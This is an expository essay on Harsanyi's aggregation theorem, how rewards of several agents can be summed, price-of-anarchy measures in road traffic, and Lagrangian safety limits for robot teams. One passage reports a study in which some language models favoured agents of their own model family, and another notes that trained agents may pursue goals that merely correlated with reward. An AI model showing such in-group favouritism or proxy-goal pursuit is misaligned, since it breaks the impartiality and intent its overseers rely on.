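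4. Now keep Bob at y0. If u_A(x) is between 0 and 1, Ann is indifferent between x and a lottery that gives x1 with probability u_A(x) and x0 otherwise. Bob gets y0 either way, so society is indifferent as well, and U(x, y0) = u_A(x) × U(x1, y0).
5. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Therefore U(x, y) = w_A u_A(x) + w_B u_B(y), where w_A = U(x1, y0) and w_B = U(x0, y1).

Expected utility already adds across the possible outcomes of a lottery, and Pareto indifference turns this into adding across people.

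Coulhon and Mongin call Harsanyi's original proof faulty and offer a general one. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, the original assumed, without saying so, that outcomes can be freely recombined. Learning agents often violate that assumption. In Clean Up, for example, nobody can eat until somebody has cleaned. The theorem still holds without the assumption, but the weights may no longer be unique. When three robots share one reward, weights of 1, 1 and 1 give the same total as weights of 3, 0 and 0.

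### Where the weights come from

The weight w_A is the amount by which society's utility rises when Ann's rises from 0 to 1 and Bob's stays at 0. The premises don't fix its size. Outcome Q from the earlier example gives the two agents 5 each, and a new outcome might give them 8 and 4. With equal weights, the new outcome ranks higher, by 12 to 10. If agent 2 has four times the weight of agent 1, Q ranks higher, by 25 to 24. Both rankings satisfy every premise of the theorem.

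Pareto indifference alone allows zero and negative weights. Harsanyi noted that excluding negative weights requires another postulate. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a stronger Pareto principle, under which one lottery is better than another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. This makes all the weights positive, but not necessarily equal.

We can always set every weight to 1 by changing the units. If Ann's weight is 2, we can double all her utility numbers and give her a weight of 1. An unweighted sum therefore means little until we have a way to compare Ann's unit with Bob's. Greaves accepts in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the theorem therefore supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

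Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights from a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Swapping Ann's level with Bob's must then leave the total unchanged, so their utility functions can differ only by a constant, which cancels out when we compare outcomes. The principle makes sense only if we can tell when Ann and Bob are equally well off. Karni and Weymark (2024) add a different impartiality axiom, for cases where two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. It leads to a sum in which everybody's utility runs from 0 to 1. For rewards, this would mean rescaling every agent's returns before adding them, which papers that report a plain sum of returns do not do.

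Harsanyi's theorem also assumes one fixed set of individual preferences, so by itself it allows the weights to change whenever someone's preferences do. Mongin (1994) proved a version in which a single rule must cover many possible sets of utilities, and argued that this answers at least one of economist Amartya Sen's major objections.

### Is utility the same as welfare?

Sen's best-known objection is that the theorem, though valid, does not support utilitarianism. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent a person's ranking of lotteries, but they need not measure how well off the person is. Suppose that utility is the square root of welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities add up to about 4.47. If one has 10 and the other 0, the sum is about 3.16. The equal outcome has the higher sum of utilities, although total welfare is 10 in both. So society could rank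 outcomes by a sum of utilities without ranking them by total welfare. John Weymark later formalised the objection. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount how economists first acclaimed the theorem as pathbreaking in social ethics, before this objection led to the criticism that it was hardly relevant to the field.

Harsanyi replied that anyone who accepts the axioms will choose social policies by a weighted sum of utilities anyway. Refusing to call those utilities welfare would then be, as Greaves quotes him, a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This doesn't meet Sen's point, because calling the utilities welfare doesn't show that their sum measures welfare. Ng (1999) defends Harsanyi more directly, arguing that the two kinds of utility are the same apart from where zero lies.

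Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but words like "well-being" did not settle how much better. If so, there was no precise quantity for utility to misrepresent, and Harsanyi was free to use choices under risk to define one. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) is not persuaded by attempts to rescue the argument through measurement theory, though he concedes that one of them, by John Broome and Mathias Risse, correctly identifies a feature of expected utility that he and Sen had ignored.

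Even if Sen is right, the theorem implies that, given impartiality, the right attitude to inequality in welfare has to match the right attitude to risk in welfare, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out. If an even gamble between 0 and 10 units of welfare is exactly as good for a person as 5 for certain, society should add up welfare, but if the certain 5 is better, society should give extra priority to the worse off.

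Greaves's defence is harder to use for learning agents. The designer sets the reward for each apple or delivered packet, so a return has a size before anyone ranks lotteries. An agent that maximises expected return is also indifferent to risk by construction, so its return counts as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for its objective. This fact about the training objective does not show that 10 apples are twice as good for anyone as 5.

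### Fair lotteries and equal outcomes

Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 to imposing the independence axiom on society. Suppose that Ann and Bob both want a good that only one of them can have, and that it would be equally good for either to get it. Giving it to Ann for certain then has the same social value as tossing a coin for it. Many people think the coin toss is better, because it gives Bob a chance. If Ann gets the good with probability p, society's expected utility is

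p × U(Ann gets it) + (1 − p) × U(Bob gets it)

This is a straight line in p, so the coin toss at p = ½ is never better than both certain outcomes. Diamond accepted the axiom for an individual's own choices, but thought society may also care about how it reaches an outcome.

A defender of the axiom can say that a coin toss is useful for its effects, such as preventing favouritism, and that these effects should be counted in the outcomes. Broome goes further and counts unfairness itself as a harm to the loser, so losing after a fair draw is a different outcome from losing without a chance. This preserves the axiom but makes the proof harder to defend, because the proof relies on combining outcomes freely into lotteries, and "Bob loses after a fair draw" cannot occur in a lottery where Bob never had a chance.

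The same problem arises in Escape Room, where three agents each lose 1 so that two others can each gain 10. If the designer fixes the roles permanently, three agents have an expected return of −1 and two have an expected return of 10. If the agents draw lots for the roles before each episode, each has an expected return of 3.4. The sum of expected returns is 17 in both cases, so by that measure drawing lots is no better than fixing the roles.

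Pareto indifference also has critics. In the proof, suppose that x and y are good outcomes, and x0 and y0 are bad ones. Lottery L gives a good outcome to both people or to neither, while M always gives one to exactly one person. Each person's chances are the same under L and M, but someone who values equality for its own sake can prefer L. Greaves accepts that this is a principled reason to reject the premise. The objection challenges the step that produces the additive formula, which treats L and M as equally good.

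The premises also depend on everyone using the same probabilities. Suppose Ann is 90% sure that it will rain, and Bob is 90% sure that it won't. They make a bet in which the loser pays 3, the winner receives 2 and 1 is wasted. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, although together they are certain to lose 1. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that society can respect unanimous preferences both before and after the event when the probabilities are known, but not in general when they are uncertain, and that Harsanyi's theorems don't extend to uncertainty for essentially the same reason. Total welfare W avoids this problem if every J_i is calculated with the environment's true probabilities, but a sum of the agents' own forecasts of their returns can have it.

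### The separateness of persons

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), objected to adding up different people's utilities at all. A person can sensibly accept a painful year for the sake of several good ones, because the same person lives through all of them. A society that adds up utilities applies this reasoning even when one person loses and another gains. In Escape Room, an agent that pulled the lever gets none of the reward of 10 that another agent collects at the door.

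Harsanyi's reply rests on another of his arguments, in which an observer has an equal chance of taking anybody's place, along with that person's tastes. A rational observer who cares about each person's utility will choose the society with the highest expected utility, which is the average over its members. Harsanyi notes that, for a fixed number of people, the average and the sum define the same social welfare function apart from a constant factor.

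Rawls also asked what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, but he thought they would pick the arrangement whose worst position is best. This minimum rule can be very demanding. In the earlier example, it ranks 4 for everyone above 20, 20 and 3, which average about 14.3. Greaves calls the rule a highly non-standard decision theory.

The observer argument shows that adding utilities can be impartial, since each person's gains count equally. It doesn't show that the losers receive anything in return, which was Rawls's complaint. That complaint doesn't obviously apply to three robots pushing a package for one owner, but it would if the robots worked for three rival owners.

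### When one reward function can replace several

Researchers have since proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem for reinforcement learning. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a single agent with several reward functions R_1, …, R_k and an objective that ranks policies by their expected returns J_1, …, J_k. They ask when a single scalar reward function that depends only on the current state and action would rank all policies the same way, given the same environment and discount factor.

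They prove that if any such reward function exists, then a weighted sum of the original rewards also works:

R(s, a) = w_1 R_1(s, a) + … + w_k R_k(s, a)

This result is harder to prove than Harsanyi's theorem in one respect, because Harsanyi's premise covers every lottery over a finite set of outcomes, while an agent can produce only the lotteries that some policy generates, over a possibly infinite set of trajectories. But it makes a weaker ethical claim. Skalse and Abate do not require the objective to prefer a policy that is better on every reward, so the weights can be negative.

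They show that four objectives have no equivalent single reward, apart from special cases:

- maximise the lowest of the returns;
- maximise one return and use the next only to break ties, and so on down a list;
- maximise the number of returns that reach their thresholds;
- maximise one return, provided that another reaches a threshold.

A safety constraint usually takes the form of the rule about thresholds and a single remaining return, where the negative of the safety cost must reach the threshold. The example with P and Q shows why no single reward is equivalent to this rule. With a harm budget of 1.5, the agents do best when they bring about P in half of the episodes. But any weighted sum of the total and the harm changes linearly with the share of episodes that end in P. The sum is either highest at a share of 0 or 1 or the same at every share, so a fixed penalty gives the agents no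 reason to stop at one half. At a penalty of 2/3 per unit of harm, for example, every mixture scores 10, including those over budget.

Maximising the minimum expected return can't be expressed as maximising a weighted sum, for the same reason that a preference for Diamond's coin toss can't. If an agent gives one unit of reward to Ann with probability p and to Bob otherwise, the lower of their two expected returns is highest at p = ½, but no weighted sum of those returns has its only maximum there.

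Skalse and Abate prove a related theorem that bears on Sen's objection. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. If a designer thinks that the value of a return is its square root, so that a certain 5 is better than an even chance of 11 or nothing (2.24 against 1.66), the designer cannot in general build this into a new reward function. It may be possible in a particular environment where many trajectories cannot occur, but only with detailed knowledge of that environment.

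These results depend on requiring the reward to capture the designer's whole ranking of policies. If the designer only wants to make one policy optimal, some reward function will always do so, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate require the whole ranking because training in complex environments rarely finds the optimum, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

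The theorem applies to a group if we treat the k rewards as belonging to k agents and imagine a central controller that chooses for all of them. If the controller learns from a single ordinary reward, and this reward reflects a ranking based only on the agents' returns, the ranking must be equivalent to one given by a weighted sum of those returns. This doesn't show that adding is morally right, because nobody has to use a single reward. Algorithms already exist for ranked objectives and for constraints, and Skalse and Abate sketch one for any smooth function of the returns. A designer who wants to protect the worst-off agent can train for that directly.

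### What kind of thing a reward is

The utilities summed in Harsanyi's theorem belong to individuals whose preferences matter to society. Whether rewards belong in such a sum depends on what they represent. A reward may be a training signal, a proxy for somebody's interests or, more speculatively, a measure of the agent's own welfare.

Pareto indifference has little appeal for training rewards, because a designer chooses them to produce useful behaviour. If two joint policies give every robot the same expected return but one of them scratches the floor, people can still prefer the other. The designer may also change the rewards to help learning. Hughes and colleagues trained agents on rewards that included penalties for inequality, but measured the group by the apples it collected. Adding up the modified rewards would have given a different score. In a simpler case, if agent 2 learns from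 its own reward plus agent 1's, the sum of the training rewards counts agent 1's apples twice.

On this reading, the sum is an engineering score, and calling it "social welfare" adds nothing to it. It should rank joint policies as the designer would after seeing what the agents do. The navigation task of Zheng and colleagues suggests that it may not, since the safety constraint slightly lowered the mean return even though many more teams got all four agents to the goal.

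When an agent acts for a person, such as a driver or a patient, the theorem can apply to that person's preferences. The return must then represent the person's utility, including their attitude to risk. For example, if the agent can earn 0, 5 or 10, the person should be indifferent between a certain 5 and an even chance of 0 or 10. If they prefer the certain 5, the return misrepresents their preferences even though it ranks the three outcomes correctly. Researchers could test this by offering people choices between lotteries, or try to infer the reward from people's behaviour. But most methods for learning a reward from behaviour fit a single ordinary reward function, and Skalse and Abate warn that in many situations no such function describes the person's preferences.

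People's actual choices also sometimes violate the axioms. Harsanyi suggested using a person's "true" preferences instead, those they would have with perfect information, logic and care. That makes the theorem easier to defend, but evidence of those preferences is harder to get, because a record of what somebody chose is no longer enough to establish them.

Even a perfect model of each person would not determine how much weight to give each person's utility. Harsanyi pointed out that two people can have identical preferences among lotteries and still differ in their levels of utility, because preferences fix neither the zero point nor the scale. Comparing utilities between people therefore requires separate evidence. One method health economists use is to ask how many people with one condition would have to be helped to balance a benefit to people with another. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk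 observe, this method assumes that value is the sum of people's well-being, so its results can't be evidence for that assumption.

The remaining possibility is that a reward measures how well things are going for the agent itself. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) say in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* that it is uncertain and contested whether language models have welfare. They cite Robert Long and colleagues, who argue that such models could have some form of sentience, or agency robust enough to make them subjects of welfare. But the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, and Jaan Aru and colleagues argue that language models lack the neural features associated with it.

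Even if trained agents can have welfare, that would not show that reward measures it. The best argument that it does starts from theories on which welfare consists in having one's preferences satisfied. A trained agent acts much as though it prefers a higher return, so if such dispositions count as preferences, the return is a natural measure of how far the agent satisfies them. One objection is that training uses reward to change the agent, and the trained agent may pursue something else that merely correlated with reward during training. Language models also typically receive no reward in ordinary use, although a model with welfare would presumably still have it then. Evidence that reward measures welfare would therefore have to show what the trained system prefers, and that its preferences follow reward in situations unlike those in training.

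On theories that equate welfare with good and bad experiences, treating rewards as welfare also requires evidence that the system has experiences and that these get better as the reward rises. Rewards are an awkward guide to experiences because designers can move rewards from one step to another without changing which policies are best. Skalse and Abate mention potential shaping, a standard technique for doing this. Two agents could then behave identically throughout an episode while receiving high rewards at different moments, and it is hard to see why their experiences should differ at those moments.

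Cassel and colleagues placed five language models in seven settings and recorded, for example, whether a model comforted a distressed subagent or gave up its place in a computing queue for a coworker. They call what they measured "apparent" welfare regard because behaviour is only indirect evidence, and a model that shares resources may be pursuing some larger goal. The experiments did not test whether the recipients have welfare. The results suggest that models would be poor judges of how much weight each agent should get. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both showed more regard for recipients from their own model family, which conflicts with the impartiality that an unweighted sum requires.

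## Road traffic: how units and zero points change the total

Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights, so anyone who adds up returns without weights assumes that the units are already comparable. Road traffic is a good test of this assumption because researchers routinely add up drivers' travel costs and can measure them in minutes or in money. Since these are costs rather than rewards, a lower total is better.

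### The price of anarchy

Suppose 100 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two roads. The long road always takes 100 minutes. The short road takes one minute for each driver on it, so 30 drivers need 30 minutes each. If everybody takes the short road, each driver needs 100 minutes, for a total of 10,000, and this is an equilibrium because nobody gains by switching. A planner who sent 50 drivers down each road would reduce the total to 50 × 50 + 50 × 100 = 7,500 minutes, the lowest possible.

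The price of anarchy is the total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, here 10,000/7,500 = 4/3. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou introduced the measure in 1999, and Roughgarden and Tardos later proved that it is at most 4/3 in any road network where delays rise linearly with traffic (Halpern, 2008, *Computer Science and Game Theory*). With nonlinear delays it has no upper limit. For example, if the short road stayed almost clear until nearly everybody used it, a planner could eliminate most of the total travel time by sending a few drivers the long way.

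Suppose that the short road passes a school, and a safety rule limits it to 20 drivers. The total becomes 20 × 20 + 80 × 100 = 8,400 minutes. This is 900 minutes, or 12%, more than the optimum of 7,500, but 1,600 minutes less than the total of 10,000 when drivers choose freely.

### Changing one agent's unit

All these figures treat one driver's minute as equal to another's. Returns often come without such a common unit. Consider two outcomes for two agents, this time in rewards:

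| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original returns | 6 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Agent 2's returns multiplied by 3 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 6 = 10 |

Agent 1 prefers X and agent 2 prefers Y in both rows. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by 3 doesn't change how the agent ranks lotteries or its best response to the other agent, so the equilibria stay the same. But X has the higher total in the first row and Y in the second. A safety rule that bans X therefore has a loss at the optimum of 1 in the first row and 0 in the second.

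The price of anarchy also depends on the units of each player's payoffs. For rewards, it is the best total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) gives a two-player game in which it is 3/2. Multiplying one player's payoffs by 3 changes it to 13/8, although the equilibrium stays the same.

In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The best total is 6, from mutual cooperation, compared with 4 at the equilibrium. Tripling player 1's rewards raises the total for mutual cooperation to 9 + 3 = 12, but the total is 12 + 1 = 13 if player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates. A ban on defection therefore lowers the best achievable total by 1 after the rescaling, though it had no effect on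 it before.

Shilov and colleagues point out that game theorists can predict what the players will do without comparing one player's utility with another's. The designer makes that comparison when choosing a welfare function.

Software can change the units of reward without anyone noticing. Some training code divides each agent's rewards by a measure of how much they vary, to make learning more stable. Summing the rescaled rewards then gives a large weight to an agent whose rewards vary little, even though this has nothing to do with its interests.

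### Moving the zero

Replacing X with Y lowers the total from 7 to 6, a fall of 14%. If we add 100 to each agent's return, the same change lowers the total from 207 to 206, a fall of 0.5%. In an episode of 1,000 steps, an extra reward of 0.1 per step adds 100 to an agent's return. If the agents cannot change the episode's length, the extra reward does not change which policies are best.

The same thing happens on the roads if every driver first has to spend 100 minutes on an access road. This doesn't change anyone's choice between the two later roads, but the worst equilibrium now totals 20,000 minutes and the optimum 17,500, so the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 8/7. The loss from the school rule is still 900 minutes, but it falls from 12% of the optimum to about 5%. A planner could make either problem look smaller by counting more travel time that drivers' choices don't affect.

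A percentage is meaningful if the scale's zero point is meaningful. Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) note in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that the 4/3 bound makes sense as a ratio if one accepts a driving time of zero as a meaningful reference point. Zero completed trips is also a meaningful reference point, so the percentages for the simulated road network are meaningful. The package-pushing robots' return, however, combines rewards whose zero points the designers chose. Adding a constant bonus would change the MACPO team's percentage loss, but the team would still have lost about eleven times as many points as the SafeDiSTL team.

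This is how some typical claims fare when the numbers change but the agents' preferences do not:

| Claim | Each agent gets a new zero | All get the same new unit | Each gets its own new unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 prefers Y to X | survives | survives | survives |
| Banning X lowers the best total | survives | survives | can fail |
| Banning X lowers the best total by 1 | survives | fails | can fail |
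| Banning X lowers the best total by 14% | fails | survives | can fail |
| Banning X costs twice as much as another ban | survives | survives | can fail |
| Agent 2 earns less than agent 1 | can fail | survives | can fail |

A claim that a safety rule makes every agent worse off stays true under all three changes, because it doesn't compare agents. Claims about the size of a loss hold under fewer changes. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) prove in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* that when agents share a unit but not a zero point, ratios of differences between totals are essentially the only numbers that stay the same. For example, the school rule's loss of 900 minutes is 36% of the 2,500 minutes that selfish routing wastes. This percentage is the same with or without the access road, and in minutes or hours.

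### What has to be comparable

A sum of returns requires differences to be comparable between individuals, so that a one-unit gain for Ann counts as much as a one-unit gain for Bob. Levels don't have to be comparable, so we can add up the minutes two drivers save without knowing which driver has the better life.

Several theorems in social choice theory make this precise. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, summarise results by Sen, Roberts, and d'Aspremont and Gevers. The theorems start from three conditions on the social ranking:

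- If every agent is better off under one outcome than under another, the first ranks higher.
- The ranking of two outcomes depends only on the agents' returns in those two outcomes.
- Small errors in the returns do not produce sudden jumps in the ranking.

Together these imply that a single function of the agents' returns can represent the ranking. Its form then depends on what we can compare:

| What we can compare between agents | Welfare function that fits |
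|---|---|
| Levels only: who is worse off, but not by how much | the lowest return, given a further condition that favours the worse-off |
| Differences only | a weighted sum |
| Differences and levels | the average, adjusted for inequality |
| Neither | none that treats agents equally, unless there is a fixed benchmark outcome |

If the agents' names should not matter either, all the weights in the sum are equal. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this result does not involve lotteries, and its proof for two agents is very short.

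1. Take two outcomes with equal sums, such as (6, 1) and (4.5, 2.5). Since each agent's zero is arbitrary, we can subtract 4.5 from agent 1's returns and 1 from agent 2's. This leaves (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5).
2. These differ only in which agent gets 1.5, so they are equally good. The original outcomes must then be equally good too.
3. Now compare (4.5, 2.5) with Y, which is (4, 2). Both agents do better under (4.5, 2.5), so it ranks above Y.
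4. X is (6, 1), which is as good as (4.5, 2.5), so X also ranks above Y. The same steps work for any two outcomes, and the one with the larger sum always wins.

The argument changes each agent's zero point separately, so it does not use levels, but it keeps the agents' units the same. If each agent can also have its own unit, the same reasoning leads to a contradiction. Rescaling each agent's rewards can turn (4, 2) and (1, 3) into (3, 1) and (1, 3). The second pair are equally good, because swapping the agents turns one into the other, so (4, 2) and (1, 3) must be equally good too. Then (4, 2) is only as good as (3, 1), although both agents prefer (4, 2). No ranking can satisfy all the conditions, so the last row of the table needs a benchmark.

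When some benchmark outcome is worse for every agent, the Nash product is the suitable function. It multiplies the agents' gains over the benchmark. If a change of unit triples one agent's returns, every product triples and the ranking stays the same. For example, if the benchmark gives both agents 0, Y beats X by 8 to 6 with the original returns and by 24 to 18 after the change.

But the product depends on the benchmark. If the benchmark gives both agents −100 instead, the gains are 106 and 101 under X, and 104 and 102 under Y. X then has the higher product, 10,706 to 10,608. The Nash product therefore requires a judgement about the benchmark instead of one about units.

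The product also leaves out information that a planner may have. In their study of cost aggregation, Shilov and colleagues apply it to farmers who share irrigation water. Each farmer i gains q_i per unit of water and holds water rights c_i, which serve as exponents in the product. The q_i multiply every allocation's score by the same factor, so the best allocation divides the water in proportion to rights. This is sensible if nobody can verify the q_i. But even if the planner knew that one farm gained ten times as much per litre as another, the product would still divide the water in proportion to rights, whereas an unweighted sum would give all of it to the farm that gained most per litre.

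### An invariant price of anarchy

*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a price of anarchy that stays the same when units and zero points change.

1. Give each traveller i a reservation cost, c_i^max. This is the cost at which the traveller would give up the journey.
2. Replace the cost of each outcome s with a cost saving, c_i^max − c_i(s). A traveller who minimises cost also maximises this saving, so the equilibria do not change.
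3. Decide what is comparable between travellers, and choose a welfare function W of the savings to match.
4. Divide the highest attainable W by its value at the worst equilibrium.

An access road adds the same amount to a traveller's cost and reservation cost, so that amount cancels out in step 2. If travellers have separate units, Shilov and colleagues use the product of the savings. A change of units multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in step 4 by the same number, so that number cancels out too.

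If travellers share a unit, more functions are available:

W = Σ_i w_i × (saving_i)^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

The weights are w_i, and ρ sets how much the planner dislikes inequality. At ρ = 0, the function is the weighted sum of savings. As ρ approaches 1, it ranks outcomes as the Nash product does, and as ρ grows without limit, it ranks them by the lowest saving. If only differences were comparable across travellers, the planner could use only the sum. The other rankings are available because the reservation cost gives every traveller a zero point and the planner treats two travellers with equal savings as equally well off. Treating them this way is a substantial further assumption, since one traveller may have a high reservation cost only because missing the journey would be a disaster.

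Shilov and colleagues are not always consistent about these assumptions. They say the sum requires comparable levels, although their own definition does not require them. In one example, they associate the lowest saving with utilities that are "not comparable at all", but identifying the traveller with the lowest saving requires comparing levels.

The example has two travellers and three links, one of which slows down with traffic. One traveller cares more about time, the other about distance and money. The question is whether to put a toll of 4 on the congested link:

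| Welfare function | Price of anarchy, no toll | Price of anarchy, toll of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of savings | 1.055 | 1.086 |
| Product of savings | 1.134 | 1.057 |
| Lowest saving | 1.143 | 1.143 |

The toll makes the outcome less efficient by the sum, more efficient by the product, and neither by the lowest saving.

They then simulated 14,178 trips on a simplified map of Zurich, with business travellers, commuters and leisure travellers who value time differently. As the toll rose, the price of anarchy tended to rise and then fall. It peaked at a toll of about 0.00016 francs per kilometre for the sum and 0.00022 for the lowest saving. Raising the toll from 0.0002 to 0.0006 made the outcome considerably more efficient by the sum, but not by the other two measures. By the lowest saving, no toll in the tested range did better than having none. (A toll of 0.00016 francs per kilometre comes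 to 16 centimes per 1,000 kilometres, which would hardly change anyone's route, so the units may be wrong.)

These results show that the choice of welfare function can reverse whether a policy is judged good or bad. They are weaker evidence about whether tolls benefit travellers. Each ratio compares the equilibrium under a toll with the best assignment under the same toll, so it can fall even if everybody is worse off than before. The formulas also subtract what travellers pay without counting the revenue as a benefit to anyone. The group sizes cancel out in Shilov and colleagues' ratio, so a small group of travellers counts as much as a large one, although they describe the product as weighted by demand.

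The larger difficulty is that the new measure, though independent of arbitrary units, depends heavily on the reservation cost, which planners would have to estimate. In the example with 100 drivers, suppose that each would give up the trip at 200 minutes. The total saving is 10,000 minutes at the equilibrium and 12,500 at the optimum, so the ratio is 1.25. If they would give up only at 1,000 minutes, the savings are 90,000 and 92,500, and the ratio is 1.03, although the roads and the 2,500 wasted minutes are the same. For Zurich, Shilov and colleagues assume that travellers have no convenient alternative, so they set the reservation costs high, which pushes the ratio for the sum towards 1.

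### Minutes, money and the 0–1 scale

The simplest way to get a common unit is to count something physical, such as minutes. One argument for minutes, given by Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, is that everyone has 24 hours in a day. Counting minutes treats all delays of equal length as equally bad, whether they affect a patient on the way to hospital or a tourist with a free afternoon.

Planners often convert time into money instead, using what travellers would pay to save an hour. This can reverse the result. Suppose a safety rule delays a business traveller by 10 minutes and saves a leisure traveller 30. In minutes, the total improves by 20. If the business traveller would pay 60 francs to save an hour and the leisure traveller 15, the business traveller loses 10 francs and the leisure traveller gains 7.50, so the total worsens by 2.50. Adding francs treats a franc as worth the same to both,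 although people may be willing to pay more simply because they have more money. This matters much less if the winners actually compensate the losers, because a positive total then means everybody can come out ahead.

When rewards have no physical unit, a common fix is to set each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, the rescaling that Karni and Weymark's axiom leads to. Economists call the resulting sum relative utilitarianism. The rescaling removes arbitrary units and zeros, but it assumes that going from worst to best matters equally for every agent. An agent choosing between two nearly identical routes then counts as much as one whose journey might take ten minutes or three hours.

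The rescaled sum also depends on which outcomes are in the set. With only X and Y, each agent scores 1 for the outcome it prefers and 0 for the other, so X and Y tie. If we add an outcome Z that gives both agents a return of 0, agent 1's returns run from 0 to 6 and agent 2's from 0 to 2. X then scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and Y scores 0.67 + 1 = 1.67, so adding Z makes Y win even though both agents rank Z last. Hall and colleagues give a similar example, in which changing a third outcome breaks a tie between the other two.

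This is a serious problem for measuring the effect of safety constraints, because they work by removing outcomes. If a rule bans Z and the designer then rescales the returns, Y's total no longer exceeds X's, although neither outcome has changed. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this way of adding utilities "extremely unsatisfactory" because it is sensitive to such alternatives. Some defenders reply that the set of outcomes should include the best and worst that could happen to each person. That makes the ranges stable, but somebody has to decide what belongs in the set, and there is little basis for choosing a learning agent's worst imaginable return.

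Gonczarowski and Segev propose a narrower range that uses only the Pareto frontier, the outcomes where no individual can be made better off without making another worse off. Each individual's worst outcome on the frontier scores 0 and their best scores 1. An outcome's inefficiency is the highest attainable average score minus that outcome's average score. They prove that this is the only measure that satisfies six axioms, apart from the choice of one overall unit. Z is not on the frontier, so X and Y tie whether or not Z is available.

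The frontier still moves if a safety rule bans an outcome that lies on it. In the example from the start with P, Q and R, the two agents' returns are (7, 5), (5, 5) and (4, 4). P is the whole frontier, because both agents do at least as well there as anywhere else. The measure does not apply here, because without a conflict between the agents there is no range to rescale, even though banning P makes agent 1 worse off. When agents disagree about the best outcome, a designer can use the measure to compare results with and without a rule, but must calculate the ranges before imposing the rule and use the same ranges for both.

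## Robot teams with a limit on unsafe events

When robots share one reward, we don't have to compare one agent's units with another's, but we still have to compare reward with safety. If a limit on near-collisions lowers the team's return, we can ask how much return the team lost for each near-collision it avoided, and how much of the total loss came from the limit rather than from the way the robots learned.

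The usual model is the constrained cooperative Markov game, a Markov game with a shared reward and a limit d on expected safety cost. Write J_R(π) for the team's expected return and J_C(π) for its expected safety cost. The problem is then

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

### The multiplier as a price

Suppose a team of robots repeatedly carries goods across a warehouse. Crossing fast earns the team 10, with 0.2 expected near-collisions. Crossing slowly earns 6, with none. If the limit is an average of 0.05 near-collisions per crossing, the team can cross fast a quarter of the time, which earns an average of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 per crossing.

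The adjustable penalty that many training methods use comes from a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ, which cannot be negative, is the Lagrange multiplier. When the team exceeds the limit, it pays λ for each unit of excess, and when it stays under, it earns a credit at the same rate. If p is the share of crossings that are fast, the calculation goes like this:

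1. The return is 6 + 4p and the safety cost is 0.2p, so L = 6 + 0.05λ + (4 − 0.2λ)p.
2. If λ is below 20, the team does best by always crossing fast, and L = 10 − 0.15λ.
3. If λ is above 20, it does best by always crossing slowly, and L = 6 + 0.05λ.
4. The team's best score therefore falls until λ reaches 20 and rises afterwards. At its lowest point it is 7, exactly the best return within the limit.

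The multiplier of 20 is the increase in the team's return per unit increase in the limit. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.06 near-collisions lets the team cross fast 30% of the time, which raises its return by 0.2 to 7.2. With a limit of zero, the return is 6, the same as if a shield blocked fast crossings. Once the limit reaches 0.2, it no longer restricts the team, and the multiplier is zero.

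In this example the price is the same at every limit below 0.2, but usually it changes. Let V(d) be the best return within limit d, and let λ* be the multiplier there. A policy that is best for some other limit d' is still one of the policies that the Lagrangian at d compares, so it cannot score above V(d). Its safety cost is at most d', which gives

V(d') ≤ V(d) + λ*(d' − d)

Loosening the limit by one unit therefore raises return by at most λ*, and tightening it by one unit lowers return by at least λ*. Each further one-unit reduction in unsafe events lowers return by at least as much as the one before.

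This argument assumes that the lowest point of the Lagrangian equals the best return within the limit, as it does in step 4. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) relies on an earlier proof of this for single agents, which requires that at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. A team may also need a shared source of randomness. Crossing fast a quarter of the time works only if all the robots go fast on the same crossings, and robots that randomize independently will often move at different speeds.

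The learner keeps adjusting λ during training, so a warehouse team that responds immediately to each change would never settle on one policy. When λ is below 20, the team always crosses fast and exceeds the limit by 0.15, and when λ is above 20, it always crosses slowly and stays under the limit by 0.05. So λ rises three times as fast as it falls and spends a quarter of the time below 20. Averaged over training, the team makes a quarter of its crossings fast, which is the correct proportion. But a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either a reward of 10 with four times the permitted near-collisions, or a reward of 6 with none.

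### Cautious learners and unused limits

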